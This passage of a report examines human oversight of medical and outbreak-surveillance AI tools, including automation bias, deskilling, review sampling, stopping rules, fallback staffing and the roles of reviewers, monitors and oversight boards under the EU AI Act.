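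The same measure works for any task of telling two kinds of case apart, including recognising cardiac arrests in the Danish calls. Across all 169,049 calls that the software processed, it identified 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers. The software also raised a false alarm on 2.6 per cent of other calls, compared with 0.4 per cent for dispatchers. These figures give a d′ of about 3.0 for the software and 3.4 for the dispatchers. By this measure, the dispatchers were better at telling arrests from other calls, and the software found more arrests because it raised the alarm more readily.

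A more sensitive alarm may still be the right choice when missing a cardiac arrest can be fatal. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that acting on every alert would have identified 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest identified, and a 2.7 per cent increase in all ambulances sent.

### An illustrative calculation for breast screening

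The following invented numbers illustrate the effect of rare errors on a reviewer's work. Suppose that 10,000 women have a mammogram and 60 of them have cancer. The AI flags 600 examinations, including 54 of the cancers. It clears the other 9,400 and misses 6 cancers among them, or about 1 in every 1,570 cleared examinations.

Suppose a radiologist now reviews everything the AI has cleared, catching half the missed cancers and wrongly recalling 3 per cent of the healthy women. She finds 3 cancers and recalls about 282 healthy women, or 94 for every cancer. By comparison, Sánchez's figures for the AI group of the MASAI trial work out at between two and three false recalls for each cancer detected by the whole screening process.

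The radiologist's d′, which measures her discrimination, is about 1.9. The table shows what would happen if her d′ stayed the same but she became more willing or less willing to object.

| Healthy women she wrongly recalls | Missed cancers found, out of 6 | False recalls | False recalls per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 94 | 48 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 282 | 94 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 939 | 216 |

If she were told to be more suspicious, she would find more cancers, but with more false recalls for each one. Being better at telling cancers from healthy scans would lower that ratio. If she still found half the missed cancers but wrongly recalled only 1 per cent of the healthy women, there would be about 31 false recalls per cancer found.

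The assumption that she catches half may be generous. In a study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers found 38 per cent of missed cancers and raised a false alarm in 5.5 per cent of readings that the first reader had correctly cleared. At those rates, this example would produce about 224 false recalls per cancer. However, those readers knew or could guess that the set contained many cancers, so they would probably recall fewer women in ordinary screening.

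About 1 in 11 flagged examinations shows cancer, so the radiologist mostly has to dismiss false alarms without dismissing the 54 real cancers. A single catch rate for flagged and cleared images would hide the difference between this task and finding the rare cancer among the cleared images. Rarely overriding the system on cleared images doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. When only one output in 1,570 is wrong, even a careful reviewer should rarely object, and most of her objections will be mistaken.

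### What helps people catch errors?

Displaying the AI's uncertainty has the most direct support, because the 2026 trial of traffic-light ratings randomly assigned doctors to see the ratings or not. But this is only one trial, it used written cases, and the range of possible effects is wide. A rating for each case at least helps reviewers see where to look harder, while warnings that are too general may not help. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

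Telling reviewers who or what produced an opinion may also help. When Sossavi and colleagues revealed whether the first reader was a person or software, second readers corrected an error in 19.1 per cent of cases, compared with 13.6 per cent when this was concealed. The researchers chose at random which cases came with this information, but only four radiologists took part as second readers.

Reading independently first would plausibly help, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In the NHS eye-tracking study, readers found far more of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, so an unaided first reading should preserve some of those detections. But the study did not test whether readers would keep their own opinion after seeing the AI's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists who reassessed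 their initial judgements with AI, suggests that some would not. Trainees sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Recording the first judgement would at least let a hospital see when readers changed their judgement after seeing the AI's.

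Ordinary software can make it harder for radiologists to read images independently of the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of German breast screening, reports that radiologists could see in their worklist whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal before they opened it. The software also listed the examinations tagged normal separately so that they could be read faster. Some radiologists read all of these together, then switched to another program for the rest. Radiologists could therefore hardly form a first impression without knowing the AI's result, though the study does not show that this made them miss cancers.

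There is weaker evidence that time and feedback help people catch errors. None of the trials described here compared groups given different amounts of time, or groups that were and weren't told about their mistakes. Sossavi and colleagues deliberately gave their readers no feedback. Time probably does matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises research showing that people rely on an AI system more when its output is harder to check. A reviewer with too little time to check an output is in much the same position as one who can't check it at all. The paper also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, as the EDPS also warns.

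Experience seems to protect reviewers only partly. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect of training is unknown. Doctors in the 2025 trial in Pakistan were misled despite their 20-hour course, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The course might still have reduced their errors.

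### Checking text that an AI system wrote

A written summary can omit an important fact, which makes reviewing it different from reviewing a mark on an image. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) analysed 64 Reddit discussions about hospital discharge, clinical notes and AI. They used newborn discharge as a test case because nurses, doctors and parents each know part of what is needed to decide whether a baby can go home. They did not observe anyone using AI for such a discharge or measure how many errors reviewers caught.

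In one discussion, a rehabilitation clinician described receiving an AI-generated discharge summary that was well written but uninformative. It listed the medicines the hospital had started without explaining why, and did not make clear whether the patient had had a seizure. Everything in it may have been true, so a reviewer who checked only what it said could have approved it. To find the problem, the reviewer would have needed to know what was missing and check the original records or ask the people who treated the patient.

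Some users still found the tools worthwhile. One clinician who always read the summaries, checked details and added missing information estimated that the software had at least halved the time the work took. Several people valued links from each statement to its source note because they made checking easier. Others expected managers to fill any saved time with more patients, which would leave less time for checking. These accounts come from a handful of online discussions, and the researchers could not verify the participants' jobs.

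Atiku and colleagues call it "oversight asymmetry" when someone has to check an output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so effectively. For example, an epidemiologist who reviews an AI-written outbreak bulletin can correct its wording, but she can't tell that it left out a hospital's report unless she can see the source reports.

### Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

An overseer also needs to be able to do the work without the system, both to judge its output and to take over when it fails. The best evidence on whether AI weakens this ability comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths in the bowel during the examination.

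The most recent trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used the software and then fell to 36.3 per cent, which was no different from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

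Sánchez reviews a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of nineteen experienced doctors. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. The study raised concern that the doctors had come to depend on the software, but differences in the patients or the season could also explain some of the change.

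The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Several of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase. Both studies compared time periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. They do not establish whether deskilling happens or how long it would last, and neither tested radiologists who read mammograms.

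### Would outbreak analysts do better or worse?

None of these experiments involved people who review outbreak signals, and comparable studies of surveillance staff may not exist. Research on other professions has similar gaps. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says nobody has tested ultrasound operators with deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, so its advice to them relies on studies of other kinds of imaging.

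The general pattern probably carries over to outbreak analysts, who also work under time pressure with outputs that are usually unremarkable and may also give less attention to anything the software has not highlighted. The actual percentages should not be applied to them, because a radiologist can examine a marked area in seconds, whereas an analyst may wait days for a laboratory to confirm an infection. If people defer more when checking is harder, analysts could be more vulnerable than radiologists. But they may also be better protected, because teams such as ECDC's confirm alerts with official sources that do not depend on the AI.

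Emergency dispatch is a closer comparison in one respect, since dispatchers also receive live alerts that are mostly false. An outbreak tool with a similar record could lead analysts to dismiss a real cluster. But a dispatcher must decide during a single phone call, while an analyst can watch a signal for several days.

The nearest parallel to an AI system missing outbreaks may be one that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers checked its performance across 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that nobody had recognised how poorly the system performed in routine use, because clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time.

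## What procedures would working oversight need?

To find the cases that the sepsis system missed, somebody had to compare its alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. Checking the alerts more carefully would not have revealed those cases. A working procedure assigns someone to make that comparison routinely. It also specifies which outputs people review, what they see, when they can override or stop the system, what replaces it if they stop it, and what they record.

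Four papers from 2026 outline such a procedure, but none reports whether following one reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in its template for four uses of AI. Shojaei and colleagues worked from the law and one type of prostate-MRI software. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, used invented cases. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* follows an imaginary hospital that introduces software that advises on breast-cancer treatment.

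### The "Keeping an Eye on AI" framework

Gaube and colleagues describe any AI system in use as two layers. The task layer is the work itself, such as looking for bleeding on a head scan, and the oversight layer is the supervision of that work. For each layer, an organisation writes down the task, the technology, the people, and the rules and resources they work with. It then describes how overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. These four activities form a loop, because each intervention gives overseers something new to monitor.

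Human oversight can fail at several points, which Gaube and colleagues turn into five questions. Do overseers have the right information? Can they notice it? Do they interpret it correctly? Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to act? Is the action feasible in the circumstances? An analyst who never sees the articles that a classifier rejected lacks the right information, and more training will not change that. A radiologist may have all the information and an override button, but nobody on shift to give the second opinion she wants.

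Their completed template for software that reads head scans covers real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The table condenses it.

| Type of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | How often | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reporting the scans | The software's flags, heatmaps and confidence scores, compared with the image and the patient's history | Continuously | Override or ignore an output, get a second opinion, raise an urgent case |
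| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Retrain the model, change the interface, restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, departures from the approved use | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Require retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

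Filling in the template can expose problems, as in a hiring example where it revealed that two overseers might each leave a check to the other. But the head-scan version still leaves a hospital with much to decide. It lists uncertainty about when to intervene as a risk, yet it lets radiologists accept, reject or ignore each output and sets no number of errors at which senior staff should suspend the software.

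Khan and Saeed divide the life of the product into eight stages, from classifying the system to managing changes. Each stage produces a record that later stages build on. The fifth record is the oversight protocol, which covers roles, training, escalation criteria, override procedures and documentation. The order is useful because a weakness found in testing, at stage four, can become an extra check in the protocol. They suggest extending records that hospitals and manufacturers already keep, which would avoid eight new sets of paperwork.

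### Which errors should people look for?

An instruction to "review the output" is too vague, because different errors need different checks. The head-scan template lists missed bleeds, false alarms, misleading heatmaps, unreliable confidence scores, and scans that never reach the software because of a technical fault. This last problem is easy to overlook, because an unprocessed scan may look like one the software classified as normal on the worklist.

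For each error, the deployer can note how someone would discover it. A false mark is visible on the screen. A missed cancer may go unnoticed until another doctor diagnoses it. A gradual decline in performance may be visible only in totals. In the prostate example, Shojaei and colleagues suggest watching for heatmaps that drift away from the tumour even though the software still classifies the scan correctly.

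A short list is easier to use, but it can omit errors that arise from local conditions. The hospital in the compliance guide notices that the provider trained the software mainly on North American and European patients, and tells its doctors to apply "extra scrutiny" to patients of Asian or African descent. Naming the risk helps, but the instruction doesn't tell doctors what to do differently. If the hospital required a second opinion for those patients, doctors would know what to do and the hospital could check that they did it.

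### Which outputs should people review?

There are four basic options, and most services will need more than one.

| What people review | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every output | Someone can correct each error before it takes effect | It takes the most time, and attention fades when nearly every output is correct |
| Selected outputs | Reviewers concentrate on uncertain or high-stakes cases | Errors that the software makes with confidence escape review |
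| A random sample | It can reveal errors that nobody suspected | A small sample will usually contain no rare errors |
| Totals over time | Changes and differences between groups become visible | Totals do not identify the patient who needs help, and can hide problems in small groups |

The prostate software described by Shojaei and colleagues uses the second option, since radiologists read only the scans that it cannot confidently clear. Staff also send incomplete or corrupted scans for manual review. Relying on the software's confidence to select scans works only if it usually has low confidence when it is wrong. They therefore propose that radiologists also check a random sample of the scans it has cleared.

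Checking a random sample of cleared examinations often misses rare errors. In the invented screening example from the previous section, about 1 in 1,570 cleared examinations contained a missed cancer. A random sample of 500 would have a 27 per cent chance of including at least one. If the software missed twice as many cancers, the chance would rise to 47 per cent, and the radiologist might still overlook the cancer. A sample can reveal common problems, such as badly positioned images, but a programme can learn more about missed cancers by following up cleared women whom other doctors later diagnose. For prostate scans, Shojaei and colleagues similarly suggest that urologists and pathologists report cases where their findings contradict the software's.

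### What does the overseer see, and when?

A radiologist can see the software's output before, during or after her own reading. Seeing it early saves time and draws her attention to suspicious areas. The evidence in the previous section suggests that recording her own view first protects her judgement from the software's mistakes. However, this adds a step to every case, and it achieves little if she changes her answer whenever the software disagrees.

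Sometimes an AI system's output takes effect before anyone can review it. Khan and Saeed discuss software that moves head scans with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, but a patient whose bleed the software missed waits longer. An override button on the viewing screen would not prevent that delay, but the department could set a maximum wait for unflagged scans.

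The screen also needs to help the overseer judge each output. The imaginary hospital's display includes a confidence score and warns when a patient differs greatly from those in the training data. Gaube and colleagues recommend presenting such information with as few extra clicks as possible, since overseers face interruptions and a heavy caseload.

### Overriding one output and reporting a pattern

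The simplest rule lets the overseer override any output on her own judgement. This is quick and respects her expertise, but two radiologists may treat the same output differently, with no record of why. Requiring a written reason makes decisions easier to compare, but if only overrides need one, agreeing with the software becomes the easier choice. A hospital could avoid this by requiring a one-click reason for both accepting and overriding outputs in high-risk cases.

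At the hospital described in the compliance guide, a group of cancer specialists discusses each patient. If the software's recommendation differs from their initial consensus, they must discuss the rationale for that recommendation. This could stop them from dismissing good advice too quickly, but it offers no protection when the software and the specialists make the same mistake.

An override corrects one case, but the same error may affect the next patient. In the framework from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist who finds a problem she can't fix reports it to the people responsible for systemic oversight. The procedure should specify when she must report. For example, a hospital might require a report after any dangerous error, or after three similar overrides in a week. In the compliance guide, a senior doctor logs staff concerns for a monthly committee meeting. That is soon enough to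 deal with a confusing display, but too slow for a fault that causes cancers to be missed.

### When should someone stop the system?

A stopping rule needs evidence that arrives soon enough to act on, but interval cancers can take two years to appear. A programme can get an earlier warning by tracking the share of examinations that the software flags.

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a week and its software normally flags 6 per cent of them, or 60. Some weekly variation is inevitable. If the programme investigates whenever the number falls outside three standard deviations of the average, the limits are:

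60 ± 3 × √(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 60 ± 22.5

Staff would investigate any week with fewer than 38 flags or more than 82. Chance alone would cause such a week only about once in seven years. With tighter limits, staff would detect a fault sooner but carry out more needless investigations.

Crossing a limit is a reason to investigate, since a new scanner or an older group of women could also change the flag rate. A normal rate doesn't prove the software is safe, because the software could flag a normal number of images but choose the wrong ones. The programme also needs a rule for suspending the software immediately, for example if it stops processing images correctly or misses several obvious cancers.

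In one example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends the software for the affected conditions, and a governance committee restricts it to certain patients. A committee can weigh the evidence more carefully, but it may not meet for weeks. One workable arrangement would let any overseer pause the system but require the committee's approval to restart it, because restarting it by mistake could harm patients, which is worse than the delay from an unnecessary pause.

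Overseers can stop a problem without switching everything off. Shojaei and colleagues describe a hospital that stops using the software to rule out cancer on scans made with one problematic scanner setting but keeps using it for other scans. The hospital in the compliance guide can hide the software's recommendations and still display patient data. Khan and Saeed suggest returning to the last version that passed its tests.

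That last option depends on the provider. If a product runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company may retrain the model and change the product's behaviour without any action by the hospital. Khan and Saeed recommend a contract that specifies how the hospital will learn of such changes and how the provider will retest the product. Without these terms, the hospital may not know there is a change to reverse.

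### What replaces the system?

A stop button is of little use unless staff are available to take over the software's work. Suppose the same programme once had two radiologists read each of its 1,000 weekly examinations, for a total of 2,000 readings. It then cuts reading work by 44 per cent, as the MASAI trial did, and reduces its staff to match. If the software is stopped, the remaining staff can provide only 1,120 of those 2,000 readings a week.

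If the programme switches the software off and returns to two readers, it can examine only 560 women a week. The other 440 wait, and the backlog reaches 1,760 after four weeks. The programme could instead give every woman at least one reading, but then 880 women a week would have neither a second reader nor the software. With these options, a clinical lead has a strong reason to keep using a system she distrusts.

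Systems that save more work are harder to switch off. A study cited by Shojaei and colleagues found that using AI to filter out clear prostate scans reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5 per cent. Switching it off would increase their workload by about 14 per cent, compared with almost 80 per cent in the mammography example. The software in the compliance guide is even easier to switch off, because the specialists already discuss every patient.

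A screening programme has to choose a fallback for faulty software before it reduces its staff. It could keep some spare reading capacity, agree to share readers with another programme, or decide which invitations to postpone. Sharing fails if both programmes use the same faulty software. Postponing invitations is cheaper, but some women would receive a later diagnosis. The programme needs to try its fallback for a day or two to learn whether it works.

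### What should people record and report?

Shojaei and colleagues list what the prostate system's logs should capture, including:

- the software's output and confidence score;
- its version and the scanner settings;
- the time and what the user did;
- any override, near miss or note from a clinician.

One proposal is to add three short fields to the software radiologists already use: the AI output, whether anyone overrode it, and a brief reason. Fixed categories for the reason make it possible to count similar problems, although some cases will need free text. Staff also need to record what later happened to the patient, since an override may be wrong.

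These records are useful only if someone acts on them. The provider can compare errors from many hospitals, but depends on the hospitals to find out which patients were ill. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer has at most 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and at most 15 days to report other serious incidents. A hospital that waits for its monthly meeting could use up that time. The hospital in the compliance guide also has a contract that requires the provider to explain the cause of any high-priority incident within 48 hours.

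Shojaei and colleagues advise radiologists to preserve the scans and outputs during an investigation and not to attempt their own repairs. This could put patients at risk if staff took it to mean that they must leave the software running. To avoid this, staff can save the evidence, suspend the affected function and leave any changes to the provider.

An update can fix one error and introduce another, so the hospital in the compliance guide reviews the provider's new test results before installing an update. The hospital also tried the software on 100 past cases before first using it. That may be a useful number for testing software on patients who already have breast cancer, but 100 ordinary screening examinations would usually contain no cancer. A screening programme would need a much larger set, or one with many known cancers.

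### The procedure for reading mammograms

The following example applies these choices to a programme that, like the MASAI trial, uses a second reader only for scores of 10. Nobody has tested the full sequence, and it may not save as much time as the trial's arrangement did.

1. The programme lists the errors it is looking for: cancers with a low score, false marks, images that the software failed to process, and changes in accuracy after an update or on a new scanner.
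2. Radiologists read every examination. Two of them read any image that the software could not process. Each month, another radiologist also rereads a random sample of examinations with scores of 1 to 9, without seeing the software's output or the first reader's decision.
3. The worklist hides the score. The radiologist records whether she would recall the woman, and only then sees the software's marks.
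4. She can dismiss a mark or recall a woman whom the software considered low-risk. If two readers disagree, they discuss the case or ask a third. Each reader selects a reason for her final decision.
5. The clinical lead compares the number of flagged examinations with the agreed limits every week. If the number falls outside them, two radiologists read every examination from the affected scanners until she finds the cause. She suspends the software immediately after a dangerous fault.
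6. If the software is off, the programme uses its reserve readers. If there are too few, it postpones new invitations before it delays tests for women it has already recalled.
7. The programme keeps the score, the marks, the software version and both of the radiologist's decisions until it has checked for interval cancers.
8. At least once a year, staff match the screening records with later cancer diagnoses. For each interval cancer, they check what the software and the radiologist did, and they send the software's errors to the provider.

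The third step could take a few extra seconds for each of thousands of women, so a programme might first try it with only some of its readers and measure the benefit. The eighth takes less time per woman and is harder to replace, because it is the only step that checks for cancers missed by both the software and everyone who read the images.

### How outbreak teams already check signals

Outbreak teams had procedures for handling unreliable information long before they used AI. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues report that the team at the Robert Koch Institute detects events outside Germany, verifies them, assesses their importance and communicates the results. *Global public health intelligence* explains that WHO looks for signals such as an unexpected cluster of deaths or the return of a disease. WHO's main channels include its open-source system, EIOS, and dedicated email accounts through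 which partners and colleagues report events.

EIOS automates part of the first step. It monitors about 15,000 sources, assigns articles to more than 600 categories and identifies the places they mention, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*. It could therefore put an article in the wrong category or confuse Tripoli in Lebanon with Tripoli in Libya. Users have some ways to correct it. *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how they can flag articles, suggest sources and help change category definitions.

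*Analysis of signals detected by epitweetr at ECDC* (Wijermans, Espinosa and Mollet, 2020) describes how ECDC officers reviewed alerts from epitweetr, an earlier social-media tool. Like episomer, epitweetr sent alerts about unusual numbers of posts. Each alert included the location, the number of tweets, the threshold and the most common words. An officer compared it with ECDC's criteria for relevant events, searched for related tweets if necessary and then followed the agency's usual steps. These include a daily round-table meeting where, according to ECDC's *Epidemic intelligence*, staff discuss the threats they have identified and make an initial assessment of what the agency should do.

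ECDC also has a written procedure for staff who search social media themselves, the *Internal Procedure on Manual Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence*. It covers screening, filtering and validation, and has sections on records and the separation of duties. *Existence and organisation of the Epidemic Intelligence activities*, a survey of European agencies, found that all 18 written procedures covered the detection of signals, but only 12 covered verification and 10 covered filtering. People, and increasingly software, decide what to ignore during filtering, so an agency that doesn't document this step will struggle to find out why it missed something.

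Many existing steps serve as human oversight, though agencies did not introduce them for AI. The table shows what each step could catch and what a team would need to add.

| Existing step | Errors it can catch | What to add for AI |
|---|---|---|
| An officer screens alerts | Irrelevant or duplicate alerts | A reason for each dismissal, and a sample of items the software ranked low |
| The team verifies signals with official sources | False rumours, wrong places or diseases | A note when the software caused the error |
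| Colleagues discuss threats at a meeting | Poor judgements about a signal's importance | Regular figures on false alerts and missed outbreaks |
| Other people report events directly | Outbreaks that the software missed | A check of why the software did not flag them |

### Finding the outbreaks that the software never flagged

The last addition matters most, because other channels can reveal outbreaks that produced no alert. An older ECDC document lists four such channels: calls to its 24-hour duty officer, the EU's Early Warning and Response System, alerts about food and animal diseases, and a network of officers in the member states. At the Robert Koch Institute, 4 of the 20 signals reported in two weeks came from outside EIOS.

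Each month, a team could list every confirmed outbreak it had learned about from any channel and check whether and when the software had raised an alert. ECDC's *Information sources for epidemic intelligence and outbreak response* describes EpiPulse, a portal that holds both routine surveillance data and reports of individual events. ECDC could compare an outbreak tool's alerts with these records, which would be a new use of information it already collects.

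The remedy for each miss depends on its cause. If no source mentioned the outbreak, the team may need to add local media. If the software put an article in the wrong category, the provider has to correct the classifier. If the number of posts was just below the threshold, the team could lower the threshold and accept more false alerts. If an officer dismissed a correct alert, the team should examine its own criteria or workload.

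This check cannot reveal an outbreak that every channel missed. Reading some of the articles that the software ranked low might help, but it takes time. Reading a random 1 per cent of the articles from the Robert Koch Institute's wider selection of sources would add about 355 articles every two weeks to the 1,138 from its usual sources. A team could take a smaller sample, concentrated on places with few other sources of information, but it would then learn less about other places.

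### The procedure for outbreak signals

An institute that uses AI to flag outbreak signals could combine its existing steps with the missing ones as follows. This is also an illustration, and the time limits would depend on the institute's staff and the diseases it monitors.

1. The team lists the main errors: missed outbreaks, late alerts, wrong places or diseases, and large numbers of false alerts.
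2. An officer reviews every alert within a set time, such as two hours for severe diseases. She also reads a small sample of items that the software ranked low.
3. The alert shows the original text, the suggested place and disease, the number of reports and the usual number for that place. Machine-translated text has a link to the original.
4. The officer can dismiss an alert if it meets written criteria, and she records the reason. A second officer checks any dismissal that involves a severe disease.
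5. If official sources have reported nothing, she contacts the national authority. At three in the morning, she calls its duty officer. If nobody answers, she marks the signal as unverified, informs her own on-call manager and raises it at the next meeting.
6. The team investigates a sudden fall in alerts as well as a sudden rise. It stops relying on the software if the data feed fails or if it repeatedly misses outbreaks that other channels find.
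7. If the software is off, officers search a short list of priority sources by hand and tell their partners that they need direct reports.
8. The team reviews missed outbreaks every month and sends the causes to whoever maintains the software.

The two-hour limit in the second step also makes it less likely that the institute will have to argue about whether an unread alert starts the 24-hour deadline for notifying the EU.

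The sixth step is necessary because a fault in the tool can look like a fall in disease. ECDC's episomer collects roughly 5,000 posts a day. If the total suddenly fell to 500, a change in the social network's data access would be a more likely explanation than an improvement in public health. A duty officer who saw only the alerts might notice fewer of them without realising that the tool was missing data.

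An outbreak team can usually stop its software more easily than a screening programme can, because the team's other channels keep working. It would still lose some coverage, since nobody can read everything by hand. Those channels are also a weaker fallback if they rely on the same data or software. ECDC's *Long term surveillance framework 2021 2027* sets out a vision of a continuous, automated and integrated stream of surveillance data. As agencies move towards that goal, they will need to keep some ways of learning about outbreaks that do not depend on the stream, such as a telephone number that doctors can call.

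## Who should oversee the system, and how many people does it take?

The procedures for mammograms and outbreak signals both require several people, and Article 26 of the AI Act leaves the deployer to divide the work among them. A hospital that names the reporting radiologist as its overseer has filled only one of these roles.

### Four roles within human oversight

A reviewer judges individual outputs, a monitor follows the system's performance over weeks and months, and a suspending officer has the authority to take the system out of use. All three answer to an oversight board, which sets their limits and decides whether the organisation should keep the system. The table suggests what each would need.

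| Role | Competence | Authority | Information | Protected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Can do the task without the system and knows its typical errors | Override any output without asking permission | The original image or text, the output and the system's known limits | Enough minutes per case and a cap on cases per shift |
| Monitor | Statistics, and enough knowledge of the service to interpret the figures | Demand data from staff and the provider, and start an investigation | All outputs, including cleared cases, with overrides and later outcomes | Fixed hours every week, and more after an update |
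| Suspending officer | Knows the service, its fallback and the harm a stop could cause | Suspend the system at once and start the fallback | The monitor's figures and the number of staff available | On call whenever the system runs, with a deputy |
| Oversight board | Clinical, technical and legal knowledge, and a voice for the public | Approve restarts, staffing, budget and continued use | Error rates, workload, complaints and outside audits | Regular meetings, and a way to meet within days |

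The roles call for different knowledge, so one person will rarely suit them all. Laux (2023) points out in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that a doctor using an AI system must understand both medicine and the system, whereas an auditor may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. For example, a radiologist can see that the software has marked healthy tissue, but she can't tell from her own cases that it has begun to miss more cancers at one site. An analyst who notices this in the totals may be unable to read a mammogram.

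At an outbreak desk, the duty officer is the reviewer. The monitor could be an epidemiologist who compares the software's alerts with confirmed outbreaks each month. The on-call manager could suspend the tool, and the institute's management and someone from outside could serve as the board.

A small institute may have to combine roles, but making the reviewers the only monitors is risky because they would judge their own mistakes. It is also risky for managers to use waiting times to assess the officer who can suspend the system, because she then has a reason to leave it running despite doubts about it.

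Even if any overseer can pause the system, the organisation still needs a suspending officer to call in reserve readers, decide which invitations to postpone and inform the provider. A radiologist halfway through a reading session can't do all that.

### Responsible for a system she cannot check

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that clinicians are held responsible for AI systems they have no means to verify. A clinician at the bedside cannot inspect the model to find out why it gave its answer. The software may let her override it, but the hospital may in effect penalise her for doing so, because an override can take extra time and require extra tests. The paper borrows the term "responsibility choreography" to describe how clinicians are still blamed for decisions they no longer have the power to make.

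The paper accepts that medicine has always shared responsibility among teams, consultants and protocols, but argues that AI is different. A colleague can explain her contribution and others can question it, whereas nobody responsible for the patient may be able to reconstruct how the AI reached its result. Agreement between doctor and AI also gives limited reassurance. The paper cites an estimate that clinicians make "false confirmation" errors, uncritically accepting an AI's agreement with their first assessment, in 5 to 30 per cent of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

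The paper proposes five conditions for what it calls meaningful human control. Clinical judgement takes priority over the system's output, nobody forces clinicians to follow an automated pathway, the system is traceable and explainable, patients know about its role, and clinicians retain authority, including over the choice of tools. The paper also says clinicians have a duty to consult a tool that demonstrably reduces errors, but not to defer to it.

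The paper makes a philosophical argument and did not test whether its conditions improve care. The objection is strongest where the reviewer is the only overseer. A radiologist doesn't need to work out the software's miss rate if a monitor tells her what it is. She can then be responsible for her reading, the monitor for the figures and the board for the decision to keep using the product. However, dividing the work doesn't explain individual outputs, and it creates a new risk that each person assumes another is checking. The hospital therefore has to write down who is responsible for each kind of failure.

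*Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, a 2024 comment by Van Voorst, draws on round tables with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers in a five-year EU-funded project. Van Voorst reports that responsibility for algorithmic decisions was unevenly distributed and that oversight deteriorated when clinicians lacked digital literacy. Such discussions can show how clinicians experience the work, but not how common these problems are across hospitals.

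Her subtitle refers to balancing digital literacy against "professional strain". Training is an obvious remedy for poor digital literacy, but it takes time. If a hospital adds an AI course and a review duty to a full clinic, it increases the strain on the people whose attention it needs. That is a reason to set aside working hours for training and review, and to reduce caseloads to match.

### Planning for overseers who fail

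The EDPS takes up the idea of institutionalised distrust, which Laux wrote about when the AI Act was still a draft. Laux applies it both to people who help make the initial decision, such as a radiologist who uses AI to decide whether to recall a patient, and to people who review decisions afterwards, such as an auditor who examines the logs.

Either kind of overseer may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A radiologist might not recognise the software's errors, or might hurry because her employer tracks how many images she reads. An auditor might lack the statistics to detect bias, or might be lenient with a company that could hire her again. More training would help with competence but do little about incentives.

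Laux favours getting evidence that overseers can do the job before a public body relies on them, preferably from experiments that test people and the system together. Such a test would take a screening programme staff time, but it could reveal before launch that the programme's readers miss most of the software's errors. He also suggests rotating outside auditors so that they don't become dependent on one client. Each new auditor has to learn the system, so he recommends only some rotation, combined with a minimum level of competence.

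Adding people doesn't reliably improve decisions. A second person can guard against one who is careless or corrupt, but Laux argues that two people are almost always too few for their separate errors to cancel out. He would add a third where the aim is better judgement. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes, so they need rules on whether to vote, debate or require unanimity.

Laux takes these ideas from theories of democracy, in which elections and courts protect people against unreliable officials. He does not claim to have tested them on AI, and he calls for local studies of how particular overseers behave with particular systems. His most useful point for staffing is that a hospital needs someone with different incentives to check its reviewers' work, rather than relying on the reviewers to be conscientious.

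### How much reading did the MASAI trial save?

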